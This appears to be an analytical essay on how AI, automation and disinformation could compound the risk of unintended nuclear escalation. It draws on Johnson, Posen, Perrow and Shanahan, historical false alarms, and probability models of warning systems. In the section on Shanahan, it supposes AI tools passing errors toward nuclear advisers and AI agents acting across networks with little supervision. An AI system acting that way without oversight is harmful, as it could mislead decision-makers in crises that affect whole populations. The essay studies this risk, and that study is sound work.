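# How AI and autonomy could compound the risk of unintended nuclear escalation

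## Unintended nuclear escalation and the claim that AI compounds it

Unintended nuclear escalation is a rise in the scope or intensity of a conflict between nuclear-armed states that the party causing it did not intend. Strategists have worried about it since the 1950s, fearing, for instance, a false radar alarm or a small nuclear power tricking larger ones into war. In 2021 James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies then at Dublin City University, revisited these fears in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, arguing that artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems aggravate several weaknesses of nuclear crisis management at once, and that these weaknesses may worsen one another.

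### The wording of the claim

The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a short essay that Johnson drew from the article, makes the claim most plainly. It names three features of the digital age that make nuclear crises harder to manage than before: information complexity (more data than people can check, from systems that depend on one another), the growing automation of nuclear command systems, and disinformation. Johnson writes that these might "feed into one another with uncertain and potentially self-reinforcing effects".

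In the journal article, the same sentence covers a fourth factor, nuclear multipolarity, which is the existence of several nuclear-armed states whose rivalries are linked. The article gives multipolarity its own section, but the essay omits it. It reappears later in 2021 in the conclusion of Johnson's *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, where he describes it as intensifying the competition for military technology. Johnson does not explain the omission, but he may have left multipolarity out because the number of nuclear powers is a political fact rather than a digital one. Leaving it out narrows the claim, since the number of pairs of factors that can interact falls from six to three.

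The hedges in the sentence ("might", "uncertain", "potentially") should be taken at face value, since in 2021 the claim was a hypothesis with a proposed mechanism. Johnson attributes war to a breakdown in human bargaining rather than to technology, but argues that AI, drones and faked videos make the breakdown more likely or harder to repair. He illustrates the danger with four invented scenarios of interference by third parties, and ends by calling for war games to test how these factors affect human decisions to escalate.

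Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* followed in 2023. The Arms Control Association's admiring review, *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), quotes a sentence on the limits of rational deterrence as the book's dark conclusion, and that sentence had already appeared in the earlier article. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Johnson (2025) brought the subject to an international commission on military AI set up by the Dutch government.

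### Accidental, inadvertent and catalytic escalation

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), which Johnson relies on, defines escalation in general as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Escalation is vertical when intensity increases and horizontal when scope widens. Because thresholds depend on what the participants believe, two governments can disagree about whether anyone has crossed one. The strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, from minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. Johnson argues that AI adds rungs and shortcuts to this ladder, so each side may misjudge where the other believes it stands.

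Accidental escalation results from a mistaken or unauthorised act, or from a technical fault. According to the Modern War Institute essay, the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. If it had struck in response, the escalation would have been accidental because the decision would not have been properly informed.

Inadvertent escalation begins when one side deliberately does something it thinks is harmless but the other side sees as crossing a threshold. In Johnson's example, NATO reinforces its troops in the Baltic region to deter Russia, but Moscow might read the move as preparation for an attack and respond in kind.

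In catalytic escalation, a third party sets two nuclear-armed states against each other. The Nautilus Institute's *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* describes the Cold War version, in which a small nuclear state (understood by readers to be China) would provoke a war between the superpowers and come out of it the least damaged. The escalation counts as unintended even if the third party intended it, because the two states that fight did not mean to start that war.

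The types of escalation can overlap. Suppose an outsider breaks into one state's nuclear command network and disguises the intrusion as the work of that state's rival. The victim concludes that an attack is coming and strikes first. This is catalytic escalation because a third party set it off. It is also inadvertent if the intruder only wanted to spy and thought the intrusion harmless. The victim's own strike, however, is a deliberate act based on a false belief. The label therefore depends on whose act one classifies, and it is least confusing to classify the act that starts the chain.

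Johnson uses a similar case to argue that the types of escalation can overlap, but he classifies catalytic war inconsistently. In the January article he lists deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation, then classes catalytic war as "accidental", although a third party triggers it on purpose. By October he had made it a separate type, yet he still wrote that the third party "accidentally" breaches the victim's threshold. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A more reliable sensor reduces technical faults but does much less against someone who feeds it false data. A government cannot deter an accident with threats, as Johnson points out, but it can sometimes thwart a saboteur in advance.

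### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack and gives and carries out orders. It must ensure that the weapons are always ready when a legitimate authority orders their use and that nobody ever fires them by accident or without authority, two requirements that are in tension.

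Outsiders know more about the American system than about any other. A land-based missile takes roughly thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that or less. If the government wants to respond before the warheads land, it must complete every step within that time. The exact timings are secret, and except for the assessment figure, those given below are rounded from common public estimates.

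Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines within about a minute of launch. Ground radars detect the missiles some minutes later, which provides a physically different check. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre, have less than three minutes to assess the first signals, according to the open sources that Johnson cites. Johnson also describes these officers as deciding on a nuclear response, but that is a separate stage, and in the United States only the president can authorise one.

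If the officers judge the warning credible, a conference call connects the president with military commanders and advisers. In public accounts, the briefing and decision together usually take less than ten minutes, and less still if the missiles come from a submarine. The military then checks the president's identity and sends the order as a short coded message, which takes a minute or two. Crews of land-based missiles can fire within a few minutes of receiving the order and submarines in about fifteen, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

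Neighbouring states have less time at every stage. Johnson expects the pressure to be worse between India and Pakistan, and worse still where one side has poorer warning systems than the other.

How much these minutes matter depends on nuclear posture. Launch on warning allows a state to retaliate once its sensors detect an attack, before the attack lands. This protects missiles that an enemy could otherwise destroy on the ground, but the decision to launch rests on sensor data alone. The posture also sharpens the fear of having to use the weapons or lose them, which erodes crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. Entanglement, the sharing of sensors, command links, bases or missiles between nuclear and conventional forces, makes an attacker's intent harder to judge. An attacker who hits a shared radar to win a conventional battle also blinds part of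 the nuclear warning system, and the defender cannot know which effect the attacker intended.

Machine learning could enter this chain at several points. It is software that derives its procedures from large sets of data instead of only following rules a programmer wrote. At the assessment stage, it might sort signals or flag unusual movements. Autonomy is a separate property, the ability of a system to choose among courses of action for itself, in uncertain situations, in pursuit of a goal. It comes in degrees. A trained classifier that only advises an officer has almost no autonomy, even though it relies heavily on machine learning. A crude mechanism that fires when a signal stops would act alone without using any machine learning.

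In October 2021 Johnson wrote that states had not yet integrated AI into nuclear targeting, command or launch systems. He considered what would happen if they did, and what AI in conventional weapons and in the public information sphere might do in the meantime. By 2026 attention had shifted towards large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Horowitz (2026) lists miscalculation by machines, AI-induced accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the proposed dangers. The claim that AI compounds the risk also relies partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but Horowitz adds that this bias may become less common as people gain experience with AI.

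### Posen's three causes, and what Johnson did with them

Johnson's account of inadvertent escalation draws on a theory by Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) warned that a major conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they neither intend nor wish to make. Posen (1992) developed the argument in *Inadvertent Escalation*, a study of East-West military competition in Europe during the 1980s. He argued that nuclear escalation can arise as a "natural accompaniment" of ordinary fighting on land, at sea or in the air, because conventional operations and nuclear forces interfere with each other. This can happen without a mindless accident or a leader who prefers escalation.

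Posen names the security dilemma, the fog of war, and offensive military doctrine as three causes of unintended escalation. Johnson accepts all three and examines how AI affects each.

The security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. It is worst where attack looks easier than defence and observers cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Johnson adds that AI makes conventional weapons better at finding and hitting targets, so a rival may see a threat to its nuclear deterrent whatever the owner intends. He also borrows Jacquelyn Schneider's "capability/vulnerability paradox". When armed forces depend on digital networks to fight well, their enemy has a reason to attack those networks first, and they have a reason to strike before they lose them. Johnson concedes in a footnote that the opposite is possible, because a first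 strike against information may look less worthwhile when nobody can control all the information in circulation.

The fog of war is the confusion that surrounds any military campaign. It weakens leaders' control over their own forces, makes defensive moves harder to recognise and increases the fear of surprise attack. The traditional cause is a shortage of reliable information. Johnson adds that a surplus can also cause it, when commanders receive more reports than they can verify and adversaries use AI tools to plant false ones. He calls the effect of such techniques in a nuclear crisis "less understood and empirically untested".

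Johnson follows Posen most closely on doctrine, arguing that armed forces that plan to attack early and deep will endanger the other side's nuclear weapons, whether or not they intend to. AI could help conventional forces track submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would make counterforce (an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces or the systems that command them) possible with non-nuclear weapons. Johnson thinks that whether such an attack would succeed matters less than whether the adversary believes it would. He also cites a finding from psychology that people accept greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and infers that a government that fears for its survival may gamble.

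Johnson's adaptation considerably widens Posen's theory, which dealt with wars already under way, by adding crises, public rhetoric and third parties. It rests on less evidence, though. Posen examined the forces in one actual confrontation, while Johnson reasons from concepts and brief illustrations about tools that were mostly still to come. Johnson also lists ways AI could lower the risk. AI in early-warning systems might reduce false alarms and help a country such as China tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one.

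Some doubts about unintended escalation predate the concern about AI. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books on nuclear competition, treats the prospect of inadvertent escalation as a deterrent to war, because leaders who fear losing control have a reason not to fight. Johnson allows for this, writing that the effect of such risks depends partly on the fear they instil. If AI makes the danger both larger and more visible, the greater visibility could partly offset the greater danger.

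### Factors that add, compound or form a loop

"Feed into one another" can have several meanings, each requiring different evidence. The effects of two factors are merely additive if the risk with both present equals the starting risk plus the separate effect of each. A government could then address the factors one at a time, and reducing one would not change the effect of the other.

Two factors compound when together they raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Johnson's article contains a good reason to expect this. NC3 has so much redundancy that a single fault seldom does much harm, and the main danger is several failures at once. To use invented numbers, if two independent checks each miss 1 false alarm in 100, then 1 in 10,000 gets past both. If automation bias weakens one check until it misses 1 in 10, then 10 in 10,000 get through. The same happens if disinformation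 weakens only the other check. If both checks are weakened, 100 in 10,000 get through. The two factors together therefore add 99 false alarms per 10,000, compared with 18 if their separate effects were simply summed.

Factors are self-reinforcing, in the strict sense, when they form a loop in which an increase in one leads to a further increase in it. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral similarly, as a conflict that grows through positive feedback. Johnson describes something close to this. In a period of tension, more information flows into NC3, which makes analysts more likely to see a hostile pattern where they would see none in calmer times. If seeing that pattern raises the tension further, the loop is complete. But this loop runs between tension and information, and Johnson's account does not establish that automation, disinformation or multipolarity is part of it.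 Showing that these factors compound would not establish that either, because factors can compound without affecting each other, as the two checks in the example do.

Johnson traces all four factors to the same habits of mind, such as reading ambiguous signs as confirmation of what one already believes. These habits will lead a frightened government to trust both a false report and an automated warning too quickly. The two errors would then appear together even if neither influenced the other, which could mislead anyone looking for compounding effects in real crises.

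## Information complexity

Johnson uses "information complexity" to mean the volume, speed, variety and doubtful reliability of the data that reach decision-makers, combined with the interdependence of the systems that deliver them. Before Johnson, Hayes (2015) complained in *Nuclear command-and-control in the Millennials era* that very few leaders or strategists paid attention to the new complexity surrounding nuclear command. He thought this complexity might contribute to loss of control and rapid escalation.

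Complexity differs from uncertainty, which means knowing too little. A government with one blurred photograph of a missile base is uncertain, though its information is simple. A Chatham House paper on nuclear decisions likewise treats complexity and uncertainty as linked but separate. Complexity also differs from overload, which means having more information than people can process in the time available. A larger staff or a later deadline can relieve overload without changing the data. Complexity is only one cause of the fog of war. These distinctions matter in practice because another sensor may reduce a government's uncertainty while adding to its overload.

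### The four V's

Johnson describes the data using the US Air Force's four V's. *The Big Data Imperative* (Hamilton and Kreuzer, 2018) traces three of them to the industry analyst Doug Laney and explains why the Air Force added the fourth.

- Volume is the number of data points, which has grown from the tens of thousands of rows that fit in a spreadsheet to millions or billions.
- Velocity is the speed at which data arrive. For military intelligence it is also the speed at which commanders want answers.
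- Variety is the range of formats and sources, such as satellite images, intercepted conversations and social media posts.
- Veracity, the Air Force's addition, concerns how much of the material is noise or irrelevant. The more there is, the more room an analyst's bias has in deciding what counts.

Hamilton and Kreuzer report that three hours of intelligence work supported a raid by 293 bombers on Schweinfurt in 1943, while more than 600 hours supported one fifteen-minute segment of a sortie in a 2006 raid in Iraq. The head of the American agency that analyses satellite imagery estimated that it would take eight million analysts to examine by hand the commercial images expected over twenty years.

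These figures come from air campaigns, in recent years mostly against insurgents who hide among civilians. Nuclear warning begins with a few sensors built to detect one kind of event. The four V's therefore apply much better to the days before a possible launch, when a government tries to judge its rival's intentions from troop movements, intercepts and rumours, than to the few minutes after an alarm.

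They also leave out the interdependence of entangled nuclear and conventional systems, which Johnson adds. He notes that because the parts depend on one another, nobody can calculate the probability of accidental nuclear war from the failure rate of any one part.

### Dependence on data that may be corrupted

Johnson describes three routes from complexity to escalation. In the simplest, leaders rely on what their systems report. If a fault or an intruder corrupts the reports and nobody notices in time, the leaders will base their decisions on false information.

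Few dispute that leaders depend on such reports, but there is disagreement about how easily the reports can be corrupted. According to a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), most nuclear-armed states have some ability to mount cyber operations against NC3, but the difficulties of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated". Johnson concedes much of this in a footnote, saying that such an attack is beyond opportunistic or less sophisticated groups. He expects AI to lower the barrier but does not estimate by how much. Even without anyone breaking into a command network, however, a faulty sensor can corrupt data, and false material in open sources can reach analysts.

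People overloaded with information may fail to notice that a report is corrupt. Johnson summarises a 2009 review by David Bawden and Lyn Robinson as showing that people who face too much information tend to discard complex or conflicting information, settle for inferior conclusions to save time, and suffer stress. Discarding conflicting information is especially dangerous here, because a contradiction is often the only sign that a report is corrupt. Johnson also points to anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first thing one learns. If the corrupted report arrives first, people may give later corrections too little weight.

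This is good evidence about people in general but weaker evidence about warning officers, who train for the job and expect some false signals. Johnson's main historical example is also ambiguous. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States ignored a credible report as well as accepting the false one. He blames insufficient institutional checks, and the mistake happened with the data volumes of 1962, so this kind of failure does not require more data.

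### Whether overload makes leaders bolder or slower

Johnson's claim about risk-taking is the weakest of the three. In the Modern War Institute essay, he writes that decision-makers overwhelmed with information "might be willing to take more risk", but his next sentence is about "information inadequacy", which he says can lead decision-makers to abandon caution and strike first. The journal article contains only the claim about inadequacy. Evidence about the effects of too little information does not automatically apply to too much.

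Information overload can leave a leader inadequately informed, because someone with too many reports may be unable to find the one fact that matters. But Johnson supports the claim about inadequate information mainly with Robert Jervis's work on misperception and with bargaining theory, in which states may fight because each has private information about its strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. If one state has secretly disabled part of its rival's command network, for example, only that state knows the balance has shifted, and the two may fail to agree on terms that both would otherwise accept. This is a plausible cause of war, but it doesn't explain how too much data changes one person's appetite for risk.

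Overload will make a leader bolder only if three conditions hold. First, it must reach the leader, although staff exist partly to absorb it, and a president in a short emergency conference hears a few summaries. Second, it must push the leader towards mental shortcuts, which is likely given the research Johnson cites. Third, those shortcuts must favour the use of force, for which he offers little evidence. Anchoring on a past crisis can make a leader fear waiting too long, as with Pearl Harbor, or moving too soon, as with the mobilisations of 1914. People do gamble to avoid losses, which points towards force when a government feels cornered, but this effect comes from how they see their options and does not depend on overload.

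Information overload could just as well delay decisions. Officials who receive contradictory reports may ask for another report or call another meeting before deciding. Johnson himself writes that an information campaign during a crisis might delay an effective official response.

Whether delay is safer depends on what happens when nobody decides. In a false alarm under launch on warning, doing nothing means not launching, and the error becomes obvious when no warheads arrive. In a slower crisis, existing orders stay in force, so ships and aircraft continue their operations. An offer to step back goes unanswered, and the rival may take the silence for preparation. A government that fears it will decide too slowly might also delegate launch authority or automate some steps in advance, which would make its response hastier.

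Research on decision-making under stress could help, but Chatham House says nuclear weapons policy has remained fairly insulated from it. A 2014 study that Chatham House builds on found that human judgment had frequently averted disaster in cases of near nuclear use. But all of those cases ended without nuclear use, so they cannot be used to estimate how often judgment fails. Johnson cites no experiment that links overload to escalation. A useful experiment would vary the amount of irrelevant information while keeping the essential facts and the deadline the same, and record whether participants escalate, wait or ask for more information. Without such evidence, it seems reasonable to believe that overload makes decisions worse, but to remain unsure whether it makes escalation more or less likely.

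### Unexpected interactions and normal accidents

Johnson's remaining route to escalation is through errors that complicated command systems can produce and that no designer foresaw, such as a malfunction in one system that sets off alarms in another. This requires neither an intruder nor an overwhelmed leader. The premises are that the parts interact in unexpected ways, that the effects spread faster than operators can understand them, and that nothing stops them before they influence a decision to escalate. The evidence comes more from the study of organisations than from psychology.

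The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the main theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A small local fault and the operators' misunderstanding of what was happening inside the plant grew into a crisis. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his conclusion: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

Perrow argues that accidents are "normal", in the sense that they will happen sooner or later, in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that people cannot fully foresee. It is tightly coupled when a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, with little slack in between. When a system has both properties, people have neither the understanding nor the time to contain a local failure. Adding backups may not help,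 because each one makes the system more complex. Perrow places both nuclear weapons and military early warning in this category.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied Perrow's accident theory to the American nuclear arsenal and uncovered near-accidents that had not been public. His summary of the work, *Limits of safety*, names three conditions that limit safety. First, in complex organisations, redundant safety devices often create hidden common-mode failures, in which a single cause disables both the main device and its backup. Second, systems are tightly coupled, so when one fails, others soon follow. Third, members have parochial interests, which limit what the organisation learns from accidents. For instance, a unit that expects blame for a near-miss has a reason to report it quietly or not at all. In a review quoted by the book's publisher, Perrow wrote that it brought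 accident theory much closer to maturity.

Redundant checks give less protection when a shared fault can make them fail together, which is called common-mode failure. The two independent checks in the earlier example let through only 1 false alarm in 10,000, but if they shared a faulty clock or database, they might let through nearly 1 in 100.

High-reliability theory is more optimistic about preventing accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and concluded that the right habits can prevent the disasters Perrow thought inevitable. These habits include a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to simplify, and deference to experienced people on the front line, who may have to break a foolish rule in an emergency. Nuclear command can adopt these habits only in part.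 An officer who doubts an alarm may prevent a war, but it would be too dangerous to give officers the same freedom to improvise with the weapons themselves.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both theories. Perrow's normal accident theory predicts many accidents with nuclear weapons and aircraft, but no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, and airliners rarely crash. Oil refineries, which he considered less prone to such accidents, have many. The high reliability researchers chose to study systems that were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe partly because engineers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. The researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert planes.

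Leveson and colleagues observe that Sagan's near-misses can be read as proof of luck or of robust defences. The absence of accidental detonations does not settle the question either. If we assume for simplicity that the risk is the same every year, a 5 per cent annual risk would result in sixty years without an accident only about 1 time in 20, while a 1 per cent risk would do so slightly more often than not. The record is therefore evidence against a high annual risk, but it cannot distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent. Unintended escalation also differs from accidental detonation because it can begin with a valid order based on a false belief.

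Leveson and colleagues also criticize both camps for confusing reliability with safety. A nuclear command system that flawlessly carries out a launch order after a false warning is reliable but catastrophically unsafe.

They recommend examining the design of each system and removing hazards or adding slack instead of relying on backups. Some of the measures Johnson lists, such as storing warheads apart from missiles, would loosen the coupling in this way. Machine learning probably makes a system more complex, because engineers cannot work out a trained model's behaviour from written rules. Its effect on coupling depends on how armed forces use it. If software shortens analysis by two minutes, a government can give decision-makers the extra time or demand a faster response.

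### When filtering helps and when it hides doubt

AI could plausibly reduce information complexity. Hamilton and Kreuzer argue that analysts now need automated help to sift, or even adequately store, everything their sensors collect. An image without a written description may go unnoticed in an archive, but software can link it to a location, compare it with older images and point out changes. Software could also check a reported launch against data from other sensors faster than an officer could. Johnson acknowledges that several experts expect such tools to reduce overload and strengthen nuclear safety.

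Filtering reduces the volume of information and can reduce its variety by converting many formats into one. It does not by itself make the underlying data true, and it increases another kind of complexity, interdependence, because everyone downstream now relies on the filter. Hamilton and Kreuzer want more automation but still insist that "data never speaks for itself". People design the algorithms to answer questions chosen in advance, and those choices can introduce bias.

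A filter is most useful when it searches for something familiar, when its developers can test it on many past examples, and when analysts can retrieve what it set aside. Searching archived images for a known type of missile launcher meets these conditions, but deciding whether an unusual set of signals means a nuclear attack is coming does not. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there have been only two uses of nuclear weapons in conflict and relatively few crises in which leaders may have seriously considered using them. Developers can supplement these cases with simulations, but they have few real cases to check the simulations against. An adversary may also arrange the signals to fool the filter.

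Even an accurate filter can hide something a leader needs to know. Suppose a system combines two sensors and reports a 50 per cent chance of attack. Both sensors may have detected something faint, in which case it makes sense to wait for a clearer signal. Or one may have detected an unmistakable launch while the other detected nothing, in which case the urgent task is to find out whether one of them is broken or being spoofed. The leader cannot tell from the single figure which has happened. A better display would show the disagreement and where each report came from, although this would give the leader more to take in. Cross-checking has a similar limit, because sources that share the same error can agree and still be wrong.

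### Small uses of AI in separate systems

Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote his article for the September 2025 issue of *Arms Control Today*. He considers automated launch the gravest danger, but one that governments understand and can prohibit relatively easily. He is more concerned about many modest uses of AI that nobody considers together. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and far more conventional networks and sensors feed into them or could.

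Shanahan's argument suggests that an error could pass through several AI tools and reach the president's advisers. For example, an image-recognition model might wrongly label some vehicles as missile launchers. Another tool could include them in a count of forces on the move, a language model could summarise the count, and an analyst could use the summary in an assessment that eventually reaches the advisers. None of these tools belongs to the formal nuclear command system, and the advisers may not know that AI shaped what they are reading. Shanahan worries that automation bias would keep people from catching such errors, and that AI agents, which act across networks with little supervision, would make the errors' effects harder to predict.

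The risks in a chain of this kind compound only if an error in one tool makes another tool, or the person using it, more likely to err. This could happen if an analyst who sees the launcher label stops looking for an innocent explanation, or if a surveillance system responds to the label by sending more sensors to the same place, producing more material that seems to confirm it. If the errors are independent, the total risk is no more than the sum of the separate risks. To use invented numbers, if a report passes through five tools and each independently distorts 2 reports in 100, slightly fewer than 10 in 100 will arrive distorted.

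Shanahan gives no measured example of such a cascade. He writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but he considers its use in neighbouring systems almost certain. He accepts that AI could improve early warning, and he is wary of people who instinctively dismiss a machine's output. His concern will be difficult to test because, in his view, no existing model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis, and exercises and war games are crucial but not sufficient. His most practical proposal is that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, which would not prevent errors but would help leaders know where to look for them.

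## Automation in nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) relied on automation long before it used machine learning. Computers have turned radar echoes into missile tracks since the 1960s, and ballistic missiles steer themselves after launch. The useful questions are therefore at which stage a machine works (sensing, warning assessment, planning, decision, transmission or delivery) and how far it gets before a person can intervene, not simply whether a state has automated its NC3. At any stage, a machine may display data, recommend a conclusion, act unless someone stops it, or act when nobody can stop it.

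### AI at each stage in 2026

The best public evidence is on US sensing systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes US early-warning systems as semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track possible launches but human operators interpret the results. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to identify missiles. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts miss. Such a tool would extend the use of AI from sensing to warning assessment.

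These projects are still in development and do not show that AI already affects real nuclear alerts. But they complicate Shanahan's statement that no nuclear-armed state is known to intend to put AI directly into NC3, because NC3 includes the sensors, and software that discards false missile tracks would be part of NC3 once in service.

Most of what can be said about automation in Russian and Chinese systems is inferred. Both countries operate warning radars and satellites whose computers must do some tracking automatically, but neither government publishes how. China's apparent move toward launch on warning would give it a reason to speed up assessment, but that is weak evidence that it has a programme to do so. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts one documented Soviet precedent, in which officials used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American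 first strike. They fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing fears, and its biased output contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

The known uses of AI in military planning are in conventional warfare. The American military reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, in the 2026 war against Iran. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says Maven gave senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. The paper also says that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with decision-support systems, software that sorts information or recommends actions to a human who decides. Language models are the newest kind. Whether any of the three uses such software to plan nuclear strikes can only be inferred.

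There is no public evidence that any nuclear-armed state lets AI decide on a launch or pass on the order, although Russia inherited a system that comes close to automating the decision. Autonomy has been used longest in delivery. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Russia is now developing nuclear-armed underwater drones. A drone on a long underwater journey must presumably navigate for itself, but outsiders can only guess how much else is automated. If a drone leaves port only after an order to attack, its autonomy cannot start a war by misreading a warning. Autonomy in the earlier stages is more dangerous in this respect, because every later stage depends on the information they produce.

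### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had run a training scenario on a computer connected to the live warning system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that none had detected a missile.

On 3 June 1980, American command posts received reports of incoming missiles, but the number of missiles kept changing and differed from one post to another. The sensors had detected nothing. A faulty computer chip was putting false digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

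On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused a false alarm. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning to be wrong and did not pass it on as genuine. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed its report.

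On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket off Norway whose path at first resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. It was a scientific rocket, and Norway had notified Moscow in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. After tracking the rocket for several minutes, officers saw that it was heading away from Russia. Accounts differ on how seriously Russian leaders took the danger.

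The errors entered at different points. In 1979 and 1980 the computers gave false warnings although the sensors were working correctly, so checking the sensors directly exposed the mistake. In 1983 the sensor itself was wrong, and the officer judged the alarm false largely because it did not fit his idea of a real attack. In 1995 the radar correctly reported a rocket, and what it was became clear with time. A better classifier might have recognised the sunlight in 1983. It would probably have made no difference in 1979, because a training scenario is designed to look like a real attack, and software reading the same feed would also have reported one.

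### What a single alarm proves

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate Petrov's reasoning. Suppose an attack occurs in 1 of every 10,000 monitoring periods, and a detector detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of periods without an attack.

In a million periods there will be 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 99. There will also be 999,900 quiet periods, in which it raises about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alarms are real, so each alarm has about a 9 per cent chance of signalling an attack. Although the detector is very accurate, attacks are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones. If each period is a day, the example assumes an attack about every 27 years. A lower and more realistic rate would make each alarm even less likely to be real.

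Cutting false alarms by 90 per cent would raise the probability that an alarm is real to about 50 per cent, while detecting every attack instead of 99 per cent of them would hardly change it.

By Bayes' theorem, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990, whatever the odds were beforehand. If leaders in a crisis already put the chance of attack at 1 in 100, the same alarm should make them about 91 per cent sure. That confidence is justified if the crisis has really raised the danger that much, but if a forged report has only raised their fear, they will be 91 per cent sure of an attack that is 9 per cent likely. Disinformation and automated warning could compound in this way even if neither affects how often the other occurs.

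### Why warning systems need two kinds of sensor

If a second detector has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both detectors will report 98 of the 100 attacks in the same million periods, and both will raise a false alarm in only about 1 quiet period. When both report an attack, the probability that it is real is therefore about 99 per cent. However, requiring both to report an attack means missing 2 attacks in 100 instead of 1.

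This benefit depends on the two detectors' errors being independent. If 1 in 10 of the first detector's false alarms has a cause that also triggers the second, about 100 quiet periods will produce a double alarm, and the probability that a double alarm is real drops to about 49 per cent. Two satellites of the same design could easily share such a weakness. Warning systems therefore combine sensors that rely on different physics, a practice American officers call dual phenomenology. Sunlight on a cloud may register as a rocket's heat on an infrared satellite, but it returns no radar echo. Flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner lacked such a check. It acted on readings from a single sensor and contributed to fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

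Checking a warning against two kinds of sensor still leaves gaps. Radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon, which uses up minutes that a government may not have. Both sensors can also correctly detect a launch without showing its purpose. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* lists training exercises, weather and malfunctions among the events that a government could mistake for an attack or a provocation, and an exercise with real missiles would appear on both sensors. The check also protects only against errors that arise while the two sensors' data are handled separately. If a single machine-learning model interprets data from both, a flaw in that model can cause errors in both readings, however different the sensors are.

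### A model of war by false alarm

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled how the United States or Russia might start a nuclear war by mistaking a false alarm for an attack. They call such a war "inadvertent", although it is closer to accidental escalation.

The framework combines two tools. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the failures that could cause it, and separates failures that must occur together from those that are enough on their own. A Poisson process describes events that happen at random but at a steady average rate. In the simplest case, if serious false alarms occur *r* times a year on average and leaders would respond to each by launching with probability *q*, the probability of at least one mistaken launch in *T* years is 1 − e^(−*rqT*), which is close to *rqT* when the risk is small.

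The inputs are hard to estimate. *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* (2013) notes that little public data exists on how often either country has convened its emergency warning conferences, the calls in which officers evaluate a possible attack. It gives yearly American counts for 1977 to 1983 and assumes that both countries have used much the same systems and procedures since about 1975. Nobody has observed *q*, because no leader has ever launched on a false alarm.

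Any such model can therefore produce only a wide range of estimates. For example, using invented inputs, if serious false alarms occur between once every ten years and once a year, and each has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of prompting a launch, the annual risk is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. Over fifty years, the risk is between 0.05 per cent and 39 per cent.

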